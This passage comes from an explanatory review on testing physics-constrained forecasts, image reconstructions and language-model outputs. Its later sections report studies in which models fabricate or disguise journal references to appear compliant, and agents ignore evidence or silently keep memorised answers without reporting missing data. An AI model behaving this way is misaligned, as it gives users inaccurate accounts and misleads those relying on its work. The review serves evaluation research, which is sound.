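From about day four, FuXi-physics also had slightly lower errors than FuXi-base in temperature, pressure and wind. Rainfall forecasts improved most. On a score based on dry, light and heavy rain categories, FuXi-base was about 20% worse than ECMWF's conventional forecast over the first two days. FuXi-physics was only slightly worse than ECMWF's forecast for the first three days and 5–7% better after that.

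Sha and colleagues trace the improvement to drizzle, which FuXi-base predicted over places that are almost always dry, such as the South Pole. Because the corrections were active during training, too much drizzle in dry areas made the scheme reduce rainfall everywhere, including where the forecast was correct. That raised the training error, so the model learned to predict less drizzle. In the three-cell example, projection spoiled two correct values, but during training the same effect can lead a model to avoid the original mistake. ERA5 itself has too much drizzle, so FuXi-physics did not score better by reproducing a fault in the reference. However, the study compares only one trained copy of each version, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

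Conservation did not reduce the blur. In both versions, features smaller than about 1,000 km faded equally fast, and much faster than in ECMWF's forecast. A blurred forecast can still have exactly the right total, as with the storm smeared over two cells.

The dry-air correction also holds the total amount of water in the air constant, although it varies in the real atmosphere. Sha and colleagues add up the dry air between two fixed pressures, 1 and 1,000 hPa, instead of down to the ground. Pressure measures the weight of the air above, so the total mass of air between two fixed pressures can't change, and holding the dry air constant holds the water constant too. Over ten days the error is probably too small to matter, and the forecasts did improve. But in a simulation of a warming climate, the scheme would prevent the air from becoming moister as it warms.

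### Test laws that the design does not enforce

If a design forces a residual to zero, measuring it is still an easy test for bugs. A clearly nonzero value means the correction didn't run, has a fault, or uses a different definition of the law from the tester's. But the residual can't separate good predictions from bad ones, because all of them get the same score.

The residual before the correction, which was 1 mm in the three-cell example, is more useful if the developers make it available. Another option is to measure how far the correction moves the output. The projection of Chen and colleagues moved atoms by an average RMSD of 0.19 Å on PoseBusters structures, which is small compared with the 2 Å threshold. An unusually large correction is a reason to distrust an output, but a small one isn't a reason to trust it, since the forecast of 0, 5 and 5 needed no correction.

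A tester can learn more from laws that the developers didn't build in than from those they did. Both projection papers score validity on the same kinds of constraint that their methods enforce. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their method neither corrects nor scores strain from twisted bonds, the geometry of the protein's backbone or the placement of hydrogen atoms. They also ran some separate checks, in which projection changed the average deviation from ideal bond lengths by no more than 0.0002 Å. Energies from the packing of atoms also matched those of the unprojected structures, but only after a short relaxation of both sets, which may itself have removed differences.

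Their comparison with a later repair shows why such checks are worth running. They applied the same projection up to 40 times to finished structures. Validity reached 90%, but overall accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.79. A tester who looked only at clashes would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

Outside checks also find faults that steering does not fix. Scarpellini and colleagues ran PoseBusters on Boltz-1x, whose steering follows Boltz's own rules. When run with its full amount of computation, Boltz-1x produced valid poses 95.9% of the time. Groups of atoms around double bonds were often not flat, and a new model steered by the same rules had the same fault.

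For FuXi-physics, a good outside check would be to calculate the mass of dry air from surface pressure, as Kasteleyn and colleagues do, and see whether it stays constant. Another would be to test whether wind and pressure are in balance, which none of the four corrections enforces.

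## Check a reconstruction against its measurements

Mathematicians call the job of a reconstruction method an inverse problem and write it as

y = Ax + noise,

where x is the unknown object (for example, the density of each cell in an image), A is the forward model and y is the list of readings. The usual measure of data consistency is the data residual,

‖y − Ax̂‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. This is the sum of the squared differences between the recorded readings and the predicted ones.

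### How large the residual should be

Even the true object has a residual above zero, because the readings contain noise. With m readings and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each, its residual averages mσ². For 100 readings and σ = 0.5, the average is 25, and the residual falls between 18 and 32 about 95% of the time. A reconstruction with a residual of 60 doesn't fit the data. One with a residual of 2 fits them much more closely than the true object does, so it must have reproduced some of the noise. A good reconstruction usually has a residual a little below mσ², since any fitting reproduces some noise. For example, the residual of a straight line fitted to 100 points averages 98σ².

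A reconstruction that fits the noise can be far from the true object. Suppose two beams pass through the same two cells, and their noise-free readings are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 1.1x₂. For densities of 9 and 1, these are 10 and 10.1. With noise of +0.1 and −0.1, the scanner records 10.1 and 10.0. The true object has a residual of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is exactly mσ² for σ = 0.1. The only object with a residual of zero is (11.1, −1), which is impossible because a density can't be negative.

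*Dual Ascent Diffusion for Inverse Problems* (Kim, Levy and Wetzstein, 2025) defines its residual with the expected noise subtracted, so that a faithful reconstruction scores about zero, and treats large departures in either direction as bad. But the lowest residuals it reports are about 0.0025, which is the variance of the added noise (0.05²), so its figures may still include the noise. A published residual is much easier to judge if the paper also reports the value expected from noise alone.

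Their results also include a case in which the method with the lower residual produced worse images. On 100 blurred photographs, their own method had a residual of 0.0047 and a rival, DAPS, had 0.0085. But DAPS had the higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), at 25.9 decibels (dB) against 22.3 dB. PSNR expresses mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and a 10 dB increase means a tenfold smaller error. Their method's mean squared error was therefore about 2.3 times that of DAPS.

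### What the readings leave open

The smallest inverse problem has one exact reading of two cells, x₁ + x₂ = 10. Let the true densities be 9 and 1.

| Reconstruction | Predicted reading | Data residual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1), the truth | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| (1, 9) | 10 | 0 | 128 |
| (9, 2) | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Three of these reconstructions fit the measurements exactly, including (1, 9), which puts the dense cell on the wrong side. The only one that doesn't fit is close to the true values.

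The null space of a forward model is the set of changes to the object that leave every reading the same, which is every v with Av = 0. Here it contains every transfer of density from one cell to the other, (t, −t). The true object (9, 1) is the sum of (5, 5), which the reading determines, and (4, −4), which lies in the null space. A reconstruction method has to get the (4, −4) from something other than the reading. A classical method might choose the smallest or smoothest object that fits, which is (5, 5). A learned method relies on its training data, and if the left cell was usually denser in that data, the method will make it denser in the reconstruction.

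Repeating the same reading reduces the noise but leaves the null space as it was. A reading of x₁ alone would remove it.

### Invented features that the data allow

Researchers call a realistic but false feature in a reconstruction a hallucination. Haltmeier and Hwang (2026), in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, distinguish two kinds. Suppose a method adds a feature h to an object x. If A(x + h) falls outside the range allowed by the measurement noise, the feature contradicts the data. If A(x + h) falls inside that range, the feature is consistent with the data, but the data alone don't justify it. For example, if the reading is 10, accurate to within 0.5, adding (0, 3) to the true object contradicts the data because the predicted reading becomes 13. Adding (−8, 8) instead gives (1, 9), which is consistent with the data.

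A consistency check can catch only the hallucinated features that contradict the data. Haltmeier and Hwang call these unacceptable because they conflict with the only information available about this particular object. They consider hallucinations that fit the data unavoidable to some extent, since every method has to fill in the null space, the part of the object that the measurements can't detect. *MPFlow* (2026) makes a similar point about MRI, where fitting the data reduces one kind of hallucination but plausible, incorrect anatomy can remain.

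Inspecting the image cannot replace computing the residual. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) sorts hallucinations differently, into visible artifacts that a viewer can often spot and plausible details that only a comparison with the truth exposes. Either kind may fit or contradict the measurements, so a nonexistent but convincing blood vessel may contradict them while an obvious streak fits.

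Haltmeier and Hwang favour networks that start from a classical reconstruction and change only its null-space part. Such a network can't worsen the fit to the data, so checking its residual mainly catches bugs, as with other hard constraints. The starting reconstruction still needs checking, because filtered back-projection, a standard CT method, doesn't reproduce the measurements it was given when some views are missing.

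### Errors that no method can avoid

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out how large the allowed errors can get. They define the feasible set as all the realistic objects that could have produced the readings, given the noise. The set's diameter is the distance between its two most distant members. No output can be closer than half the diameter to both of those members, so whatever a method outputs, its error is at least that large for some object in the set.

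Suppose the only realistic objects are (9, 1) and (1, 9), which are 11.3 apart. The answer (5, 5) is unrealistic, but its error is 5.7 whichever object is the true one. Answering (9, 1) gives a realistic object with an error of either 0 or 11.3. A method that always gives a sharp, realistic picture can therefore have twice the error of one that gives a blurred average.

Their theorem on hallucinations covers methods whose outputs are realistic and fit the data, and whose repeated answers to the same readings lie close together. For any error size below half the diameter, the feasible set contains an object for which the method adds a false detail and is wrong by at least that much. The same is true of methods whose output hardly changes when the noise does. Better training can't remove this limit, which depends only on the forward model, the noise and the set of realistic objects. A given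 picture may still be free of such details, because the method may not fail in this way on the actual object.

If the noise never exceeds some bound ε, the readings predicted from the true object are within ε of the recorded ones. The readings predicted from any reconstruction that fits are also within ε of the recorded ones, so the two predictions differ by at most 2ε. If the reconstruction differs from the truth by one invented or missing detail, that detail therefore changes the readings by at most 2ε. Real noise often has no strict maximum, so a tester has to pick a bound that the noise rarely exceeds, and the guarantee fails whenever the noise exceeds it.

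Applying these results requires estimating the diameter, because no dataset contains every realistic brain image. Iagaru and colleagues estimate it by searching a dataset for pairs of images that both fit the readings. Adding images can only raise the estimate, so half of it is a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, but a small estimate does not prove that the worst-case error is small. The search can also fail, as it did on a set of more than 16,500 MRI brain slices, where no two had readings similar enough to count as a pair.

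### Test one detail at a time

Iagaru and colleagues also give a test for a single detail, such as a cyst that a radiologist is worried about. The test requires a known, linear forward model.

1. Check that the reconstruction fits the readings and looks realistic.
2. Copy a cyst from another scan and position it where the question arises.
3. Remove the part of this change that would alter the readings, so that only its null-space part is left.
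4. Add that part to the reconstruction and blend the edges.
5. Ask an expert to look at the result. If it looks like a real scan with a cyst, the readings can't settle whether the patient has one. If the cyst has turned into something unrealistic, the readings would have revealed it, and a reconstruction that fits them can be trusted on this point.

They tried this on brain scans with simulated readings from an eightfold faster MRI scan, which collects about an eighth of the usual data. They pasted a pineal gland cyst into an image, which still looked realistic. They then calculated the readings for the altered image and gave them to a U-Net, a common type of image network. The cyst was missing from its reconstruction. Blood vessels they had added also disappeared.

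For a mass, by contrast, the null-space part looked very unlike the original, so they concluded that no method could falsely add this mass and still fit the readings. They couldn't decide whether the altered image was realistic, so it remains unclear whether the network could miss some version of the mass.

These are a few chosen examples with one network, so they don't show how often a cyst would vanish. Each result also applies only to the detail that was pasted in, so a smaller mass would need its own test.

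### Projecting onto the data

If a reconstruction contradicts its readings, projection can replace it with the nearest object that fits them. Bacca (2025), in *Projection-Based Correction for Enhancing Deep Inverse Networks*, gives the formula

x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A) f(y),

where f(y) is the network's output, I is the identity matrix and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which gives the smallest object that fits the readings. The formula takes what the readings determine from the readings and the null-space part from the network. In the two-cell case, suppose the network outputs (8, 3). The readings give (5, 5), the network's null-space part is (2.5, −2.5), and the result is (7.5, 2.5). The squared error falls from 5 to 4.5. All of the remaining error is in the null space, where projection has no effect.

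Bacca's results are consistent with this. Without noise, projection improved some deblurred images by more than 2 dB. The gain was only about 0.2 dB in single-pixel imaging, which used 512 readings, less than 1% of the number of pixels.

Exact projection also copies the noise into the image. For a network that is otherwise perfect, Bacca shows that the expected squared error is Tr(A⁺Σ(A⁺)ᵀ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the noise is independent with variance σ², this is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of A⁺. For a single reading of x₁ + x₂, both entries of A⁺ are ½, so the error is 0.5σ². For the two nearly identical beams described earlier, the entries are 11, −10, −10 and 10, so the error is 421σ².

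A gentler version moves the output only part of the way towards the readings, by an amount set by λ. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, it improved deblurring on all four of Bacca's test sets, by 0.45 to 1.19 dB. At noise levels of 0.2 and 0.3, the gain was never more than 0.01 dB, and for two of the sets the best λ was zero, which means no correction. Bacca reports the best λ for each test set, so these results don't show how much harm a badly chosen λ would do.

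### Drawing several answers

Many generative methods can draw several reconstructions from the same readings. If the draws are at or near (9, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 8), their sums agree but their differences vary, which shows that the reading does not determine the difference. The theorem on hallucinations does not apply to a method whose draws spread widely enough. If the draws lie within less than half the distance between two realistic objects that both fit the readings, the theorem applies and the method is leaving out real possibilities.

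Agreement between draws may come from the training data instead of the readings. A method that has only seen objects with the dense cell on the left will draw (9, 1), (8.8, 1.2) and (9.1, 0.9), and its result will look certain. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, warn that mistaken assumptions of this kind can make uncertainty look smaller than it is. They propose widening the training data in one scientifically plausible direction and checking whether the change fits the readings better.

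Wang and Bouman applied this to the black hole M87*, which astronomers have reconstructed with models trained on physical simulations. When they allowed an extra compact bright spot, one appeared southwest of the ring on all four observing days. The model trained only on the original simulations had not reconstructed it. They also allowed the ring to be elliptical, but the result was inconclusive because the telescope readings are not very sensitive to the ring's shape. They caution that a better fit to the readings can't show that the accompanying changes in the null space are physically right. Checking coverage, or whether the draws spread widely enough, requires objects whose true form is known.

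### Holding some readings back

A method can't fit the noise in readings it never received. Crystallographers have relied on this for decades. They fire X-rays at a crystal, record the strengths of many diffracted beams, called reflections, and adjust a model of the atoms until it reproduces them. Their measure of fit is

R = Σ|F_obs − F_calc| / Σ|F_obs|,

where F_obs is the observed amplitude of a reflection and F_calc is the amplitude that the model predicts. *Free R value* (1992) warned that researchers could refine incorrect models to fairly good R values, and proposed computing the same figure on reflections left out of the fitting. This free R correlated strongly with the accuracy of the model's phases, which are properties of the diffracted waves that the experiment often can't measure well.

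Suppose the reflections used in fitting have measured amplitudes of 100, 50 and 50, and the model predicts 90, 55 and 45. Then R is 20/200 = 0.10. If two held-out reflections have measured amplitudes of 80 and 20, and the model predicts 60 and 30, the free R is 30/100 = 0.30. The large gap suggests overfitting. According to the Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *Free R factor* entry, the held-out set should be a small random sample, set aside from the beginning. Crystallographers often return it to the fitting data for the final rounds, after which it can't test the finished model.

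Held-out readings are most useful when they measure something new. A second reading of x₁ + x₂ would agree with the wrong answer (1, 9), but a reading of x₁ alone would show the error.

If there is only one set of readings, a tester can split it by adding noise. *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems* (Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat, 2025) does this with data fission. For a reading with error e, the tester draws a random number w from the same normal distribution as the noise. Adding w to the reading gives one copy with error e + w, and subtracting it gives another with error e − w. The product of these errors, e² − w², averages zero, which makes the copies independent when the noise is normally distributed. Each copy has twice the noise variance of the original. The method reconstructs the object from one copy, and the tester checks how well the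 reconstruction predicts the other.

Sprunck and colleagues used this method to identify which of several similar blurs had affected a photograph. It was right in 86.7% of cases, compared with 40.0% and 46.7% for two older methods, but the test used only three photographs.

Predicting readings still gives no information about the null space, so Sprunck and colleagues also compare the reconstructions from the two copies. Invented details may change when the noise changes. In one test with a network trained on brain scans, this comparison flagged all 50 knee scans and only 4% of the brain scans. It would miss an invented detail that is the same in both reconstructions.

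### When the forward model is wrong

All of these checks depend on the forward model. Suppose a beam really measures x₁ + 1.2x₂, but the forward model is x₁ + x₂. For densities of 9 and 1, the scanner records 10.2, while the model predicts 10. If σ is 0.05, the true object's squared residual is 0.04, which is 16 times the 0.0025 expected from noise, so the check rejects the true object. Projection moves the correct densities to (9.1, 1.1). Every draw that fits has a total near 10.2 instead of 10, and a held-out repeat of the beam doesn't reveal the error because it also reads about 10.2.

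Some errors do not show up in the residual. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) points out that if every recorded scanning angle is off by the same amount, an image rotated by that amount fits the data. The rotated image would also fit held-out views with the same offset.

In other cases, the reconstruction is distorted. *Towards reconstructing experimental sparse-view X-ray CT data with diffusion models* (2026) used real scans of a laser-cut test object with three fine holes. The method spread artifacts and distorted the object's features to fit readings that the forward model described incorrectly. A finer image grid narrowed the gap between real and simulated data but didn't close it. The paper attributes the gap partly to errors in the assumed X-ray spectrum and scanner geometry.

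Tests on simulated readings miss this problem if the same forward model generates the readings and reconstructs the image. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) therefore also tests methods with misaligned angles and the wrong kind of noise. To check a real scanner, a tester can scan an object of known shape and position and compute y − Ax with the known object as x instead of a reconstruction. If the sum of the squared residuals is well above mσ², the forward model or the noise estimate is wrong, and the residuals of reconstructions from that scanner can't be trusted until someone corrects the error.

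## Check that a language model kept to its data and instructions

A tester who gives a language model a table has to compare the answer with the table directly, because no forward model can turn a written answer back into the data behind it. Suppose the table lists melting points of 41 °C for compound A, 58 °C for B and 97 °C for C. The tester asks the model to name the compounds that melt below 60 °C, use only the table, and give the temperatures in kelvins.

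| Answer | Right compounds | Only compounds in the table | Kelvins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 314 K, B at 331 K | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A at 41 °C, B at 58 °C | Yes | Yes | No |
| A at 314 K, C at 370 K | No | Yes | Yes |
| A at 314 K, D at 325 K | No | No | Yes |

The columns show whether each answer is correct, uses only the supplied data, and meets the stated conditions. Measuring run-to-run consistency requires repeated runs. A model that gives the last answer in all ten runs is perfectly consistent, whether or not that answer passes these tests.

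### Ten identical lists

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to pick genes from a table of gene statistics from lung cancer patients. The table gives each gene's effect size, which is how much its activity differs between two kinds of tissue, and its adjusted p-value, which is lower when that difference is harder to explain by chance. Riasat ran each prompt ten times on each model and compared the picks with a fixed list calculated from the same statistics.

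Riasat compared lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two 20-gene lists that share 10 genes contain 30 distinct genes in total, so their index is 10/30 ≈ 0.33.

In the borderline task, the models chose 20 genes from 127 with fairly weak evidence.

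| Model | Agreement between its own runs | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An index of 0.14 means that GPT-5.2's list shared 5 of its 20 genes with the reference (5/35). Two random lists of 20 from the same 127 genes would share about 3.

The reference ranks genes by p-value alone, even though the prompt asked the models to use both effect size and p-value. Gemini 3 could therefore get a perfect score by ignoring effect size, and a model that used both could lose points. When Riasat told the models to rank mainly by effect size, GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, so it had probably been relying on effect size already. Gemini 3 kept only 3. A model that follows instructions should change its list here, because the new prompt asked for a different ranking, but Riasat counts the change as sensitivity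 to wording.

Claude's failure is less ambiguous because, in a separate ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. A tester can find such names with a line of code and no reference list. Claude also scored zero against the reference in every task, which could mean it never read the table properly. Asking a model to copy back a few rows before the test would rule that out.

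In another task, which a spreadsheet filter could do, the models had to list the 35 genes with an adjusted p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Gemini 3's list included all 35 but had an index of only 0.28, which is what a list of all 127 borderline genes would get (35/127). In the strictest task, no gene met the cutoff, so a program that always returns an empty list would have scored 1.00.

One dataset is enough to show that a stable answer can be wrong. But ten identical runs on one table are only one test of correctness, so they can't show how often stable answers are wrong or which of the three models is generally better with tables. Riasat also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero. This made high agreement between runs likely, and agreement may be lower at ordinary settings.

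### Change the data and see whether the answer follows

A right answer that names only genes in the table may still come from memory. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested for this by editing the data. The study gave 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells to agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools. Each agent answered from the original data, a copy without the evidence for the right answer, and a copy whose evidence pointed to a different answer.

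One benchmark question was which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. After Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, an agent noted that it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway. The benchmark marked this as correct.

Zhang and Li give credit for "evidence-grounded accuracy" only if an agent does all of the following:

1. It answers correctly from the original data.
2. It changes its answer, or reports that the data can't settle the question, when the evidence is missing.
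3. It gives the new answer when the evidence points the other way.

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Two runs on the same data agreed 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 had higher accuracy than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (100% versus 87%) but lower evidence-grounded accuracy (31% versus 56%). Part of Haiku's lead in evidence-grounded accuracy came from changing its answer without reporting that anything was missing.

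Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of why the agents didn't always follow the data. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, so keeping the original answer isn't always a fault. But in most of the runs where the agent kept its original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. The missing-evidence test is also harsh on multiple-choice questions, because an agent can sometimes use the remaining data to rule out the other options.

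### Consistent success and consistent failure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure run-to-run consistency by whether each run succeeds. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is ½. Dividing the variance by that maximum of ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.6² = 0.36.

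An agent that always fails has p = 0, so it gets a perfect score of (−1)² = 1 even if it gives a different wrong answer every time. This happens because the formula only uses whether each run succeeded. The Jaccard index between runs would show that the answers differ.

Consistency still adds information beyond accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs on 100 tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and always fails on the other 40, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any of them.

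The number of runs per task affects the consistency score. If every result were a coin toss, the true consistency would be 0, but the average score from five runs per task would be 0.20, because some tasks would have four or five matching results by luck. With one run per task, every agent scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks, which required web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

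Overall reliability is an average of scores for consistency, robustness to such changes and the quality of stated confidence. It improved only slightly over those two years, with a moderate gain on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general ones, while accuracy rose steadily. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

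Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible reason is that a weaker model fails more tasks on every run, and the formula counts each of those tasks as perfectly consistent. Reporting accuracy next to consistency would help separate the two explanations.

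Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is never wrong would be consistent automatically, but they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

None of those tasks was scientific, but Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found similar unreliability in chemistry. They calculated the chance that all of several repeated attempts succeed. When agents had to identify molecules from their spectra, or metal ions in a solution, this chance fell below 5% within four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent with a 50% chance on each independent attempt would succeed five times in a row about 3% of the time.

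### Conditions that the answer has to show

Scientific instructions often include conditions on how a problem is solved as well as on the result. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models obey such conditions on 334 university-level problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Each problem comes with conditions from a set of ten, and the prompt lists the evidence that the answer must contain for each condition.

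The units condition requires the model to give units when it introduces a quantity, keep them consistent, and include a short check of the result's units. If a car covers 100 m in 5 s, for example, the check is that metres divided by seconds gives metres per second. The boundary condition requires the model to substitute the problem's stated limits into its solution. If a 10 cm rod is 20 °C at one end and 50 °C at the other, and the model's solution is T = 20 + 3x, the model has to show that x = 0 gives 20 and x = 10 gives 50.

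A program checks the evidence where it can. Otherwise, two language models judge the evidence, and it passes only if both approve it. The judges may not fill in anything the answer leaves out. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, an answer with the right number fails because it lacks the units and the one-line check.

The strongest models gave the right answer to more than 80% of the problems, but no model met every condition on more than 29.6% of the 274 problems with multiple conditions. GPT-5.2 met the boundary condition in 74.8% of cases and the units condition in 38.3%. It met every condition on 55.2% of the problems with two conditions and 5.9% of those with five.

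Much of this drop follows from multiplying the pass rates for single conditions, though Su and colleagues attribute it to difficulty in keeping track of several requirements at once. GPT-5.2's pass rates on the ten conditions average about 64%. A model that passed each condition 64% of the time, independently of the others, would pass two together 41% of the time and five together 11%.

A low score can also come from answers that use the right units throughout but leave out the written check the prompt asked for. Leaving it out is a failure to follow instructions, but a tester can learn little from it about how often models confuse metres with centimetres.

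The pass rate also depends on how strictly each judge marks. With the first version of the marking instructions, one judge passed 68.7% of answers and the other 88.0%. More explicit instructions brought the rates to 79.1% and 81.4%. Two judges with similar pass rates can still disagree about individual answers, so a tester should report the share of answers on which they agree.

### Obeying the instruction by changing the facts

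A model can also satisfy a condition by making something up. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, without access to a search engine, for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The restriction to journals was deliberately hard to meet, because much of the important work on those topics appeared at conferences. Niimi ran each model with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so Niimi used its lowest setting for the run without reasoning.

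Twenty students looked up the resulting references, 250 for each model and setting. The table gives the percentage of references of each kind.

| Kind of reference | GPT-5.2 without reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Gemini with minimal reasoning | Gemini with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the condition: openly a conference paper or preprint | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Distorted: a real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
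| Invented: no such paper | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| All details accurate, whether or not it is a journal article | 56.0 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 49.2 |

(For invented papers from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, Niimi's counts give 20 out of 250, or 8.0%, although one of the paper's tables has 8.8%.)

Gemini is the clearest case of a constraint score rising while accuracy falls. With more reasoning, the share of its references that appeared to obey the condition rose from 34% to 74%, but the share with fully accurate details fell from 63% to 49%. For GPT-5.2, the combined share of distorted and invented references rose from about 13% to 22%, but fully accurate references also became more common.

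Reasoning did help with the task. The share of references that neither broke the condition nor falsely appeared to meet it (100 minus the first three rows) rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. But the remaining errors became harder to spot. When a reference names a conference, a reader can see at once that it isn't a journal article. With reasoning, one model listed Autoformer, a well-known NeurIPS conference paper, as an article in an IEEE journal, with volume and page numbers, so a reader would have to look it up to notice the error.

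The prompt required ten references with every field filled in, and gave the models no option to answer that they couldn't supply ten. Niimi recommends adding such an option, and Zhang and Li's results support this. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved how often their agents chose the original answer when the evidence for it was no longer in the data. Accuracy on the intact data didn't change.

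### Plant errors and keep a sound copy

Some researchers use language models to check lab reports for mistakes. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes testing a model for this job in the way a chemist tests an instrument, with samples whose answers are already known:

1. Write a report and verify every number in it by hand.
2. Make copies with one planted error in each.
3. Give the sound report and each faulty copy to the model in separate conversations, and ask for an ordinary evaluation.
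4. Ask the model to check again, without saying what is wrong.
5. Ask it to go through the data line by line.
6. Count the planted errors it finds and the faults it alleges in the sound report, and recalculate any number it corrects.

Lavinda tried this on a student synthesis of adipic acid, a raw material for nylon, using the free version of ChatGPT. In the correct report, 2.23 g of the starting material could make at most 3.97 g of product, and the student obtained 2.20 g, a yield of 55.5%. The model at first found three of the five planted errors. It found all five after Lavinda asked whether it was sure and mentioned that a teaching assistant had seen a problem, without saying what it was.

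One of the two errors the model had missed changed 2.75 millilitres of the starting material to 2.75 litres. The model used the larger volume, inferred that the other ingredient, hydrogen peroxide, must have run out first, and calculated a believable yield of 51.2%. Correcting the unit brings the yield back to 55.5%. When asked to check again, the model identified the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%, which a tester who only counted detections would have marked as a success.

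The sound report tests for false alarms, since a model that always says "something is wrong" would appear to find every planted error. On this report, the model calculated the yield correctly, but when questioned it raised doubts with no basis in the data, such as calling the melting point "almost too good" for the yield.

The demonstration is too small to give error rates. Lavinda ran each case once, on a model that the website didn't identify, and was the only judge of the answers. Even if the cases were independent, a model that catches only 55% of errors would catch all five about one time in twenty. One sound report is also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, so a proper test would need many reports with errors and many sound reports. It would also need a neutral request to check again, because mentioning a teaching assistant may have prompted some of the model's doubts.

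### Evidence that agents gather and don't use

An agent that runs its own experiments can ignore their results, and a score based on the final answer won't always reveal this. The problem resembles reaching a right answer by an invalid route, except that here the agent already has the evidence it needs. Ríos-García and colleagues studied it in more than 25,000 runs on eight kinds of task, from routine simulations to identifying unknown substances. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are now fairly old models.

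Researchers labelled each step in a sample of runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of position and so on. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports a sample of 619 runs. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of these runs, made an untested claim in 53%, and changed position in response to contrary evidence in 26%.

The 68% is hard to interpret because long runs offer more chances to ignore a result. If an agent obtains 20 results and has a 5% chance of ignoring each one, it will ignore at least one in 64% of runs. The rate was also highest, at 82%, in the routine tasks, where agents generally did best. Many results in these tasks may only confirm that a step worked and need no response. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, did the labelling. Its labels agreed with human experts' labels 95.7% of the time in a check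 of 25 runs.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested the use of evidence more directly by simulating organisms with known faults. Each organism had 20 genes and one fault hidden from the agents, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Agents experimented on the organism, named the fault and then proposed a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but identified the fault in only 55% of them. Changing a different gene can cancel the effect of a fault, so a successful treatment doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

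In 43 of the organisms, across all difficulty levels, another fault could also explain the first symptoms, but an available experiment could distinguish it from the true one. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One experiment isn't always enough for a diagnosis, because it may not rule out every other explanation. But in one session, three experiments in a row contradicted an agent's suspicion about a gene, and the agent blamed that gene anyway 14 experiments later.

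To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models records of finished investigations. When a record came with two possible faults and the result each predicted for every experiment, the models chose the correct fault 88–100% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they struggled to work out what each explanation predicted. A tester can check this step separately by asking a model what each explanation predicts before showing it the result.

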